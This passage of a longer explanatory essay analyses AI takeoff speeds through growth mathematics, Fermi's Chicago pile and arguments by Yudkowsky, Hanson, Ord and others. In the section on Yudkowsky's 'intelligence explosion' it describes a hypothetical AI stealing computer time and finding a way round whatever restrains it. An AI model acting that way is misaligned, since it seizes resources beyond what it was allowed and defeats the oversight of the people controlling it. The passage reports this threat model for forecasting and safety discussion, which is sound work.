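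Outsiders did not always realise that advocates had faster-than-exponential growth in mind. In his post *Takeoff Speed*, the computer scientist Aaron Roth took "singularity" to be a metaphor for exponential growth and built a toy model of what such growth would require. In the model, research accumulates at a rate equal to the system's intelligence, which in turn depends on the accumulated research. If intelligence is proportional to accumulated research, it grows exponentially. If it rises as the square root of research, it grows linearly. If it rises as the logarithm, it is still below 17 after a million time steps. Roth concluded that exponential growth requires AI research to have no diminishing returns, which he found unlikely.

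Christiano replied that few people concerned with AI safety expected exponential growth, and that more of them expected faster growth. He noted that Roth's model omits growth in the number of machines. He also disputed its interpretation of "no diminishing returns". Roth had treated a constant gain per unit of research as the most favourable natural case, but Christiano thought it at least as natural for each clever trick to improve a system by 10% as by a fixed amount. He added that semiconductor output had grown exponentially while spending on semiconductor research grew exponentially at a slower rate. In Roth's model, that implies returns that are more than proportional.

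Roth conceded that his exponential case was more plausible if breakthroughs give multiplicative gains, and said he hadn't thought of this simple point. He could have conceded more, because if every 10% gain takes the same amount of research, and AI systems do research in proportion to their efficiency, then λ is 1, β is 0 and p is 2. "No diminishing returns" can therefore mean p = 1 or p = 2, depending on whether people count gains in fixed units or in percentages. Roth's mathematics was correct, but his pessimistic conclusion came from the case he chose as the upper limit.

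### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the power-law model, everything faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, shows that this is a special feature of power laws. It starts by replacing the power of A with any function f:

dA/dt = f(A)

Growth is faster than every exponential if the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually exceeds every fixed level. (The function also has to stay positive, or A could get stuck on the way up.) A singularity requires something more. The time needed for a small gain in A is the size of the gain divided by the speed of improvement, so the total time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

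∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. It is the continuous version of the test probability theorists use for birth processes.

For a power law, the blow-up condition holds exactly when p is above 1. But growth can be faster than any exponential without blowing up. If the speed of improvement is A × log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is faster than any exponential. The integral grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of A, which also has no upper limit, so A does not reach infinity in finite time.

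The result is doubly exponential growth, in which the number of doublings grows exponentially. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself at regular intervals goes to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion. The earlier example, in which the nth doubling takes 2/n years, follows nearly the same pattern.

| Speed of improvement | How A grows | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
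| √A | as the square of time | no |
| A | exponentially | no |
| A × log A | doubly exponentially | no |
| A × (log A)² | faster than any hyperbola | yes |
| A² | hyperbolically | yes |
| e^A | more slowly than any hyperbola, until the last moment | yes |

Because some curves reach infinity without being hyperbolas, Ord uses the broader term "singular growth" for everything that satisfies the blow-up condition.

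There are further cases between A and A². Multiplying A × log A by log log A gives triply exponential growth, and multiplying by another nested logarithm gives quadruply exponential growth, still without a singularity. Raising the last factor in any of these products to a power even slightly above 1 produces a singularity.

This in-between zone is narrow, but growth could plausibly fall within it. Suppose there are A artificial researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers benefit a little from each other's work. Their total contribution is then proportional to A × log A. Kurzweil preferred this form for a similar reason, and also because it avoids infinity. He found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. Ord grants that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push growth out of the zone, and says the possibility of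 growth within it would be little more than an interesting footnote if time were continuous.

### Why generation times have to shrink to zero

Each cycle of feedback takes time. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume of the feedback rises in steps of that length. The steps are so short that a continuous curve describes the rise well enough. In AI development, one cycle may take months or years, and Ord shows that this delay changes what kinds of growth are possible.

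Suppose A starts at 1 and improves at a rate of A² per year. If improvement is continuous, A goes to infinity after exactly one year. If improvements instead take effect only at the end of each year, when A rises by the square of its current value, A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and more than 3 million after five. This growth is still faster than any exponential, but A is finite on every date.

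No choice of f can produce a singularity while the steps have a fixed length, because only finitely many steps fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if the steps vary in length but have a minimum, however short. In the continuous equations, only a narrow range of cases gave growth that was faster than exponential but not singular. With fixed steps, all faster-than-exponential growth is non-singular.

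A singularity becomes possible again if the steps get shorter. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth trip round the loop. If generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum has no limit, so only finitely many trips fit before any date. If they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many trips fit into one unit of time. Ord proves that a stepped process has a singularity if and only if it meets two conditions:

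- the generation times add up to a finite total
- A grows without any upper limit as the number of trips increases

He calls the requirement on generation times the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. Tiny gains per trip suffice if generation times shrink fast enough, but even enormous gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

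Two examples from Ord show how sharp the line is between processes that have a singularity and those that don't. If the trips are measured in years, the examples also show how little that line may matter in practice. In the first, the trips take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. This process has no singularity, but if A starts at 1, it is a 620-digit number after four trips, which take two years and a month. In the second, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This process has a singularity after a little over 100 years, but after 64 years A has risen by only 100, even though each trip by then takes less than 10^-36 seconds. Anyone worried about how quickly AI might improve has far more reason to worry about the first process, even though it has no singularity.

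Doubling time can't replace generation time in this test, because it depends on both how long a trip around the loop takes and how much A grows during it. A loop that takes one second and doubles A has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two seconds and quadruples it. In the example with yearly steps, the doubling time shrinks towards zero because the gains keep growing, while the generation time stays at one year. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero is therefore a sign of faster-than-exponential growth, but it isn't enough for a singularity.

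Yudkowsky's series grows faster than any exponential because faster machines also shorten the wait for the next generation. Moravec found that such a series can still end at a finite date with much weaker speed-ups. It does if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast. Ord discusses a modern version in which each AI system makes training the next one a little quicker, but he expects training times to hit a minimum that ends the process early.

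*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, notes that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily make the next one arrive sooner. Checking each new system may even require more resources as the systems improve.

### From a human-speed exponential to a machine-speed one

Some ways of improving AI take decades, such as developing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips. Improving the main training process takes months. Rewriting the scaffold, the ordinary software through which an AI model uses tools and plans its work, can take seconds. Ord expects automation to shorten many of these improvement loops greatly, but thinks each has some minimum length. The very fast loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so repeating them would soon stop helping if nothing else improved.

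If generation times fall to a minimum while each trip still improves A by the same percentage, growth settles into a new exponential. Ord finds this quite plausible, and describes an explosion with an opening period and three further phases:

- Human researchers set the pace, and A grows exponentially.
- AI takes over more and more of the research. Generation times fall towards machine speed, so the percentage growth rate rises.
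- Generation times reach their minimum, and A grows exponentially again, at a much higher rate.
- A approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens like a logistic.

Some invented numbers can illustrate the middle of this sequence. Suppose every trip round the loop improves A by 10%. The first trip takes 26 weeks, and each later one takes 10% less time until trips reach a minimum of one week. At its initial growth rate, A would double in about three and a half years. Trips reach the one-week minimum after about 250 weeks, when A is 19 times its original size. From then on, A doubles about every seven weeks and grows a further thousandfold in less than a year and a half.

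Without the minimum, the same process would have reached infinity at 260 weeks. A forecaster using the singular model would have been right for almost five years and then completely wrong about the next ten weeks. Ord notes that the period such a model describes well may cover a large range of capabilities even if it is short.

Progress might stall before it reaches the limit of intelligence itself. It might stop at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or because data on some subjects is lacking, or because the AI system that started the process has some weakness. There may also be limits on the speed of progress rather than its level. A maximum percentage growth rate turns the curve into an exponential, and a maximum absolute speed turns it into a straight line.

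Strictly speaking, Ord's second phase isn't faster than every exponential, because its growth rate rises only as far as the machine-speed rate. Tyler could describe the whole sequence as exponentials with a transition between them. Someone who uses "explosion" to mean a period of rising growth rates could call the transition an explosion while agreeing with Tyler about every point on the curve.

### What measurements can and can't establish

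A growth rate can keep rising without leading to a singularity, although in the power-law model a rising rate means that p is above 1 and a singularity lies ahead. Ord illustrates this with an important measure of AI that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the curve is roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite for every t. It is still very fast. After a year, the measure would be about 310 times its original size, compared with about three times at a constant 10% a month.

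There are therefore at least three grades of growth: exponential, faster than exponential, and singular. Data from a limited period can show that a growth rate has been rising, but not that growth is singular, because the blow-up condition depends on how f behaves all the way to infinity. Two processes can match until they reach a million times today's level, after which one continues towards a singularity and the other settles into an exponential. Such data can't establish the Zeno condition either, because no finite list of generation times determines the sum of the remaining ones.

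Measuring p over some range still provides evidence. Ord treats a value above 1 as weak evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 as weak evidence against it, because p may change later. Cunningham and colleagues also don't assume that the responsiveness of research to better AI stays constant. They call acceleration that lasts for a while and then fades a growth spurt, and say that even a spurt would be notable.

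*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models progress as a mixture of ordinary research and delayed feedback from AI. It finds that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the feedback amplifies itself. Large budgets can produce rapid growth while the feedback is weak, and strong feedback with a long delay may take a while to become visible.

Small measurement errors also matter a great deal near the borderline, because in the model a p of 0.98 and a p of 1.02 lead to very different futures but produce almost identical data for years. Existing measures of AI capability are nowhere near precise enough to tell them apart. Whether growth counts as faster than exponential can also depend on the scale used for capability. Ord therefore suggests that AI companies track generation times directly, and that governments might require them to report the times for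 pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from data, and for the later stage of reinforcement learning.

These limits are a reason not to reserve "explosion" for singular growth. Under the definition that Cunningham and colleagues adopt, no measurement could confirm that an intelligence explosion was under way, and a process that improved AI a millionfold in a year before levelling off would not count as one. Their term "self-sustaining acceleration" is more useful for the dispute over takeoff, because researchers could detect such acceleration while it was happening.

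## The view that an explosion is the crossing of a threshold

Some people think of an explosion as the crossing of a threshold, a point at which a process changes its behaviour. An epidemic has such a threshold, since it spreads if each infected person infects more than one other on average and dies out if the average is below one. People who hold this view usually give the example of a nuclear chain reaction.

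When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. If k is below 1, every chain of fissions eventually dies out, but if k is above 1, the number of fissions keeps growing until something brings k back down.

### The Chicago pile

In late 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built the first device with a k above 1, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. It was a large pile of graphite bricks, shaped like a doorknob, with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide set into it. Neutrons near the surface tend to escape, so each new layer raised k by giving them more uranium to hit first. Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, lowered k.

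Fissions occurred in the pile long before it reached the threshold. Uranium atoms occasionally split on their own, and each split starts a chain of fissions. When k is below 1, the average chain contains 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) fissions, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99.

*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) lists the radioactivity that the pile's neutrons produced in indium foil near its centre. It rose from 42 counts a minute at layer 15 to 470 at layer 36, 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54. The physicists plotted the square of the pile's effective radius divided by this count, which fell from 390 to 9.5 over the same layers and was on course to reach zero at about layer 56. The physicists could therefore locate the threshold without crossing it, and they inserted cadmium strips well before the pile reached that layer.

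On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, they pulled out the last cadmium rod a little at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off, because k was still below 1. According to Atomic Archive's *Time Out for Lunch*, Fermi then had the rod moved another foot and predicted that this time the trace on the chart recorder would keep climbing, which it did. He worked out the rate of increase and announced that the curve was exponential, the phrase that gives *The Curve is Exponential* its title. The reaction is usually said to have run for 28 minutes before Fermi ordered it stopped at 3.53 p.m., but Atomic Archive also gives a corrected starting time of 3.36, which would make it 17 minutes.

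With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled about every two minutes, according to most later accounts. Fermi's report is less clear. It gives a doubling every minute in one place and a "relaxation time" of about two minutes in another. The United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* uses "relaxation time" to mean doubling time. Physicists more often use it to mean the time a quantity takes to grow about 2.7-fold, in which case the neutrons doubled every 83 seconds.

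The pile produced only half a watt that day. But if its output had kept doubling every two minutes for another hour, it would have grown about a billionfold, to that of a power station.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, uses this story to show that a smooth, repetitive process can still produce a sharp change. He compares a k of 0.9994 with a k of 1.0006. These values differ by just over 0.1 per cent, and the neutron counts they produce are similar at first. After a thousand generations, a thousand neutrons become about 550 in the first case and about 1,800 in the second. After ten thousand generations, two or three remain in the first case and there are about 400,000 in the second. Yudkowsky adds that students at the University of Chicago would have been in danger if Fermi had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56.

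The indium foil measurements make this moral a little less alarming, because someone who plotted the right quantity could have predicted the threshold from a line running down to zero at layer 56. The neutron count alone rose faster and faster, with no obvious warning of where it would stop levelling off.

Crossing the threshold was also gradual. When the rod was one centimetre from its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. The neutron count would slowly climb without end on one side of that position and slowly settle on the other. Nobody watching for five minutes could have told which was happening. The Chicago pile passed critical mass without exploding, although Tyler says that a nuclear explosion begins when critical mass is reached.

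### Why the pile was slow and a bomb is fast

The pile's reaction grew slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons from fission are delayed. These come from the later breakdown of the fragments, while the rest, called prompt neutrons, appear almost at once. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the pile's k was only 0.9946 counting prompt neutrons alone. The reaction needed the delayed neutrons to sustain itself, so its growth depended on how quickly they appeared.

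If generations all take the same time T, the doubling time is

doubling time = T × log 2 / log k

When k is 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so a doubling time of two minutes implies an average generation of about a tenth of a second. Most generations in the pile were far shorter, but 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed by an average of ten seconds or more, which was enough to raise the overall average to that level.

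Yudkowsky says that if k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. That would require each generation to take less than a ten-thousandth of a second. In a graphite pile a generation usually takes closer to a thousandth, so a doubling time of about one second is probably more accurate. That would still have been disastrous, because the pile's power would have risen from half a watt to the output of a power station in about 30 seconds, leaving very little time to push a rod back in.

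A pile therefore has two thresholds. When k passes 1, the reaction can sustain itself, but it grows only as fast as the delayed neutrons allow. When k passes about 1.006, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, and the doubling time falls to a second or less. The second threshold is the dangerous one, and the pile stayed well below it.

In a uranium bomb, k is far above both. Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons, and about 0.5 of these escape or get absorbed without splitting anything, so k is about 2 (Yudkowsky puts it at about 2.3). The neutrons move fast and the uranium is dense, so a generation takes about a hundred-millionth of a second. Since k is about 2, the number of neutrons doubles about once per generation.

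An explosion equivalent to 100,000 tons of TNT takes about 1.45 × 10²⁵ fissions, or roughly 84 doublings starting from one neutron. The table shows how long those doublings would take in each case, if nothing stopped them.

| Chain reaction | k | Average generation time | Doubling time | Time for 84 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago pile | 1.0006 | about 0.1 seconds | about 2 minutes | 2 hours 48 minutes |
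| Same k on prompt neutrons alone | 1.0006 | 0.0001 to 0.001 seconds | 0.1 to 1 second | 8 to 84 seconds |
| Uranium bomb | about 2 | 0.00000001 seconds | 0.00000001 seconds | less than a millionth of a second |

All of these are exponential growth. The bomb releases about 99.9% of its energy in the last ten doublings because every exponential process produces that share of its total then. Since the bomb never grows faster than exponentially, it is a counterexample to the idea that explosions have to be hyperbolic.

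The bomb's doubling time is about 12 billion times shorter than the pile's. Its higher k accounts for a factor of about 1,200, and its shorter generations for a factor of about ten million. Generation time, a term that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* borrows partly from nuclear physics, therefore matters so much when people apply the comparison to AI. Someone who knows only that k is above 1 can predict that a process will grow, but can say almost nothing about whether anyone will have time to respond.

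A bomb also has to cross the threshold quickly. Its designers keep the uranium in pieces too small to sustain a reaction, then fire them together or compress them with ordinary explosives. If the pieces came together slowly, they would probably melt or blow apart before much of the uranium had split. Even in a successful bomb, the uranium starts to expand after about half a microsecond. Neutrons then escape more easily and k drops below 1 again, leaving much of the uranium unsplit.

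### From neutrons to ideas

The comparison between minds and chain reactions is older than Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Turing (1950) likened an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. He thought that in most minds an idea leads to less than one further idea on average, but that in a few it sets off a whole theory. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" Turing offered the comparison as some evidence for his views, but not as a convincing argument.

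The mathematician John von Neumann described a different threshold in a 1949 lecture. Machine tools usually make things simpler than themselves, yet living things have produced more complex descendants. He concluded, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, that there is a critical size below which machines build simpler machines, and above which the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that this size would be in the millions of parts, for the kinds of parts he had in mind.

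Von Neumann's threshold concerns the quality of what a machine builds, while k is the number of events that each event causes. If a machine took a year to build one slightly better machine, and that machine took another year to do the same, the first would be above von Neumann's threshold, but its descendants might still improve slowly and steadily. Good's argument needs a threshold of von Neumann's kind.

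Yudkowsky's version is closer to Turing's, because it concerns how many further improvements each improvement brings. In the 2008 post he distinguishes cycles such as fission, in which the same thing happens repeatedly, from cascades, in which one thing leads to something different. Farming was part of a cascade, since it led to trade, which led to records of debt, which led to writing.

He admits that self-improving AI would not strictly be a cycle. A programmer can't repeatedly apply the same improvement to the same line of code, so each round needs a new invention, and there is no reason to expect growth as smooth as the almost perfectly smooth growth of a nuclear pile. But if improvements triggered further improvements regularly enough, he thinks, one could look at the overall process and ask what the AI's "average neutron multiplication factor" was.

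An average taken over past improvements may not hold for future ones, because later improvements may differ from earlier ones in a way that the uranium atoms in a pile do not. Suppose each improvement leads to 1.5 others at first, but this factor falls by 10% with each generation as the easy ideas run out. The number of new improvements per generation rises for four generations, to about 2.7 times its starting level, and then shrinks towards zero, even though the process started well above the threshold.

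### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

In 2013 Yudkowsky used k to sort out three positions on what happens when an AI puts its abilities to work on improving itself.

The first is an "intelligence fizzle", with k below 1. Each gain takes exponentially more work than the last, so an AI that puts in w units of work gets back only log(w). A million units return about 14, and adding those 14 to the million raises the return by only about a hundred-thousandth of a unit. In this scenario, millions of artificial von Neumanns get only slightly more done than one, so they aren't worth building, and life goes on mostly as before for centuries.

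In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. Yudkowsky takes this seriously because the world economy, where many clever people invent things and reinvest the proceeds, has grown roughly exponentially for decades. In this scenario, AI systems gradually take over more of the economy's thinking, no single system matters much, and growth moves smoothly to a higher rate. He attributes this rough view to Hanson, without claiming that Hanson had approved the description, and cites Hanson's forecast that the economy would take between a month and a year to double.

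Yudkowsky borrows the distinction between prompt and delayed neutrons to describe the "intelligence explosion". In his account, an AI is "prompt critical" if it can quickly use its gains to improve itself further, by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing time on existing computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. By the time those gains run out, it is clever enough to design molecular machinery and use that to make better hardware. Yudkowsky expects an AI's growth to be much steeper than that of human civilisation because people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could make comparable improvements to itself.

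Combustion and explosion could both be exponential under the arithmetic of the pile. An economy that doubled every month would grow a thousandfold in ten months. Most people would call that explosive, although Yudkowsky describes combustion as leaving people some chance to react. His terms distinguish processes more by their speed and by who controls them than by the type of curve they follow.

Yudkowsky's explosion would probably be faster than exponential, though, because an AI could change the conditions of its own growth. A neutron can't add uranium to the pile or shorten the next generation, but an AI could do the equivalent by getting more computers or making itself faster. Yudkowsky makes the related point that uranium bricks won't push out a cadmium rod, whereas a capable AI might find a way round whatever was holding it back. If k rises and generation times fall because the AI has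 improved, the percentage growth rate rises too. Thorough safety measures might lower that rate by lengthening generations.

None of this is evidence that AI has a k above 1, and Yudkowsky doesn't say that it is. He writes in a footnote that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he intends no argument by analogy. He wanted to explain a simple process before a complicated one.

### Objections to the comparison

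Yudkowsky's comparison is about the change in a single nuclear pile when it goes critical, though it is easy to misremember it as being about the atomic bomb's sudden arrival in history. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, explains why the second reading is mistaken. Explosives did make an extraordinary jump in that period. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as powerful as TNT by weight. The best explosive of 1945 was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and by 1960 the best was 5 million times as powerful.

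Grace argues that chain reactions don't explain why nuclear weapons were so much stronger than chemical explosives, since chemical explosives also work by chain reactions. The jump came from moving to a source of energy on a different scale, with nothing in between, and she sees no obvious equivalent in AI. She also considers whether nuclear weapons would have started out weak and improved gradually if they hadn't needed a critical mass. Physicists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first bomb, so even gradual improvement would have fit about a thousand years of ordinary progress into that time.

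This does not refute Yudkowsky's argument, but it removes much of the support that readers may have thought the argument had. The history of explosives gives no extra reason to expect AI to arrive abruptly. Grace's description of a pile in which "little happens" below the critical mass also needs qualifying, because the count in Fermi's foil rose about 300-fold between layer 15 and layer 54.

Several readers of the 2008 post raised a more damaging problem. Fermi had a precise model of what neutrons do, which he used to predict when the pile would go critical, and he then tested the prediction. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had produced no mathematical or physical model for putting numbers on his own forecast, so the story showed at most that a sudden takeoff was conceivable. Another thought that Hanson was the one in Fermi's position, because he was drawing a forecast from a body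 of theory. Hanson himself agreed that economists' models of growth were nowhere near as precise as the model of fission, and claimed only that they seemed at least as well thought out, and as well checked against reality, as Yudkowsky's theories.

By 2013 Yudkowsky had accepted much of this. He wrote that nobody understood possible mind designs well enough to make a prediction like Fermi's about moving a rod twelve inches. He still hoped to answer the coarser question of whether self-improving AI would be below the threshold, just above it or far above it. That hope seems reasonable, but a forecaster whose estimate of k was off by one per cent could mistake a pile that dies out for one that doubles every second.

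The comparison is still useful as a warning about method. Not knowing the threshold didn't make the 57th layer safe, and a smooth record up to layer 56 wouldn't have either. But since we don't know where the threshold for AI is, it could just as easily lie far beyond anything that developers will reach.

There may also be thresholds that don't involve feedback. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests that human intelligence may have needed many ingredients, every one of which had to be good enough before the whole system worked. AI might likewise make a leap once someone fixes, say, its poor long-term memory. For example, if a job has ten steps and an AI system gets each one right half the time, it finishes about one job in a thousand. At 95% a step, it finishes about 60%. Such a leap could be large and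 abrupt, but it wouldn't cause another one, so it could happen just as well if k were zero.

### Does AI research have a multiplication factor?

AI is already improving quickly, but that doesn't show that k is above 1. At layer 54, the pile was full of neutrons, yet almost all of them would have disappeared if uranium atoms had stopped splitting on their own. People are a similar outside source in AI research, because they would go on producing improvements even if AI systems contributed nothing.

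Suppose each improvement makes AI tools good enough to bring about k further improvements. If k stays below 1, the tools multiply the progress that people make by 1/(1 − k). A k of 0.5 doubles it, 0.9 multiplies it by ten, and 0.95 by twenty. Progress could therefore become very fast without AI ever being able to sustain it alone. If k rose gradually, this speed-up would also give some warning of the threshold, as the foil did for Fermi. The warning would be less reliable than his, because generations of AI differ from one another more than layers of graphite do.

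Whether the threshold is still ahead depends on what counts as part of the loop. Tyler includes people, and people with their machines have sustained technological progress for centuries, so on his definition k passed 1 long ago. There could still be a second threshold like the pile's. Human researchers and chip factories would correspond to the delayed neutrons, and the danger would come when faster loops, such as AI systems rewriting AI software, could keep going without those researchers and factories. Cotra describes a similar disagreement over whether automated research is enough to start the loop.

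Even if we knew k, we would not know what kind of growth to expect. A pile's output depends on how many fissions are happening now, and it falls when they stop. AI capability is more like a running total, because an improvement usually remains after the research behind it ends. How that total grows depends on whether each improvement adds a fixed amount or a fixed percentage.

The table starts with one improvement and covers ten generations of equal length. Each improvement adds 10% of the original ability in one column and 10% of the current ability in the other.

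| k | Total improvements | Ability if each adds a fixed amount (start = 1) | Ability if each adds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 113 | 12.3 | about 49,000 |

Whether gains in ability are fixed amounts or percentages, ability levels off when k is 0.5. When k is exactly 1, fixed gains produce linear growth and percentage gains produce exponential growth. When k is 1.5, fixed gains produce exponential growth, as in a bomb, and percentage gains produce doubly exponential growth. So the same multiplication factor, well above the threshold, can produce either of the growth curves that the other two camps have in mind.

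## Which arguments for fast takeoff need the distinction

Different arguments for a fast takeoff depend on different kinds of growth, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

| Argument | What has to happen | Must growth be faster than exponential? |
|---|---|---|
| Present trends will carry AI far past human ability | The growth rate stays where it is | No |
| Workers that factories can copy will let the economy grow much faster | The growth rate rises once and then settles | Only while it is rising |
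| AI research will speed itself up | The growth rate keeps rising | Yes |
| The change will take everyone by surprise | AI makes a jump, or something hides the approach of a threshold | No |

### Extending a trend

The simplest argument extrapolates a measure of AI that is already growing exponentially. One such measure is effective training compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. In 2025 Forethought cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that it was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, it increases a thousandfold every three years.

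*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes the effect of increases of this size. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 wrote text that was grammatical but essentially meaningless. About four years later, GPT-4, trained with 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute, could answer sophisticated questions about science and law. This improvement didn't require the growth rate to rise. If another few years of the same growth take AI from below human ability to well above it, takeoff will be fast in calendar time, even if Tyler is right to call it exponential.

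This argument can fail if the trend stops too soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect that training runs can grow by only about another factor of 10,000 before they meet limits such as the supply of electricity, which would take about six years at the 4.5-fold annual growth they give for raw training compute. The argument can also fail if the measure matters less than it seems to, since a thousandfold increase in compute need not make AI a thousand times better at anything. A critic can make either objection without distinguishing exponential from faster-than-exponential growth.

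Extending two trends at once can produce a curve that appears to accelerate. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that total human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the combined research effort of AI systems grows at least 25-fold a year. The AI estimate is higher because each year companies can run about 2.5 times as much computing, and each unit of computing does about ten times as much research. The table applies these two rates before and after the date when AI systems together do as much research as people, with human effort on that date set to 100.

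| Years from parity | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Change in total over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 92 | 0.16 | 93 | up 4% |
| −1 | 96 | 4 | 100 | up 8% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 2-fold |
| +1 | 104 | 2,500 | 2,604 | 13-fold |
| +2 | 108 | 62,500 | 62,608 | 24-fold |

The total's growth rate rises every year because AI, the faster-growing part, becomes a larger share of it. Each part grows at a constant rate, and in this calculation AI does not speed up its own growth. The total's growth rate moves from the slower part's rate toward AI's and never exceeds 25-fold a year. Someone who measured only the total might mistake this rise for an intelligence explosion.

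MacAskill and Moorhouse use this reasoning to argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. In their model, which allows for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating each other's work, this happens if total research effort grows about 600-fold over the decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI never enters a self-reinforcing loop of software improvement and its research effort grows only fivefold a year, which is still about ten millionfold over the decade. They give such a loop roughly even odds of accelerating progress, but their main conclusion doesn't depend on it.

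### One rise in the growth rate

Robin Hanson's argument is about the economy. He expects AI to begin with brain emulations, computer programs that copy a particular person's brain closely enough to think and work as that person would. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that Hanson wrote a book about how such a world would work.

A skilled worker today takes about twenty years to raise and train. In an economy of emulations, an employer can buy another computer and copy a worker onto it. The number of workers can then grow as fast as factories can build computers, and the economy's doubling time falls from a couple of decades to the month-to-a-year range that Hanson forecasts. The argument works even if the doubling time then stays constant. On a logarithmic chart, the economy follows a gentle straight line that bends into a steep one.

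Hanson (1998) had reached a similar picture by another route in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, which describes a world economy with two modes of growth. In the familiar slow mode, people's preference for having things sooner rather than later limits rates of return. In the fast mode, only the world's wealth limits investment. He thought historical trends pointed to a switch to the fast mode in roughly a century and a half. The "singularity" of his title is this switch, so it doesn't require anything to approach infinity.

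AI now looks unlikely to begin with brain emulation, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. But the argument still works, because it requires only some kind of worker that factories can make. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "industrial explosion" in which robots mine materials, assemble more robots, and build the factories and power stations those robots need. Adding machines has so far brought diminishing returns because people had to work alongside them, but that limit would disappear if robots could replace nearly all of those people.

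With fixed technology, a robot economy grows exponentially for as long as raw materials last, like Christiano's machines that build more machines. If the robots and their factories doubled every year, they would multiply about a thousandfold in ten years. Physical replication could in principle be much faster. Forethought gives the example of fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, growing a new brain for each fly.

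Technology would probably improve during the expansion. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that since 1976 the price of solar panels has fallen more than 200-fold while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so the price has halved about once for every 2.2 doublings of capacity. Suppose robots followed the same pattern, and a robot at half the price took half as long to earn back its cost. Each doubling would then take about 73% as long as the one before, making growth hyperbolic. If the first doubling took one year, the thousandfold expansion would take three and a half years instead of ten.

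Faster-than-exponential growth would strengthen the economic argument, but the argument doesn't need it. Hanson's forecast depends on a single rise in the growth rate, so showing that growth rates can't keep rising doesn't refute it. A critic would have to show that the rise won't happen, perhaps because robots can't do some essential part of the work, or that it will be much smaller than Hanson thinks.

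### Research that keeps speeding itself up

Only the argument about AI improving AI research needs a rising growth rate. Each improvement has to make the next arrive sooner, many times over.

Some forecasts need growth that is faster than exponential. A thousandfold gain in a single day, the kind of event Bostrom had in mind when he wrote of takeoff in minutes to days, requires a doubling every 2.4 hours. Effective training compute growing tenfold a year doubles about every 110 days, 1,100 times slower. It is hard to think of a single change that would multiply the speed of research by 1,100 overnight, but a long series of smaller speed-ups might, if each made the next one easier. Even that may not be enough, because Forethought puts the theoretical limit at about a hundred times the recent pace. Effective compute would then double every day or so, and a thousandfold gain would take about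 ten days.

Whether AI research will speed itself up depends mainly on the returns to research, but high enough returns wouldn't determine how long takeoff lasts. Forethought roughly estimates that progress has about a 50% chance of accelerating if AI automates only the work on its own software, about 75% if it also automates the research and design of chips, and about 90% if it also automates the mines, robots and factories that produce them. These figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation. Each addition also brings longer delays. Training a new model takes about three months, putting a new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years.

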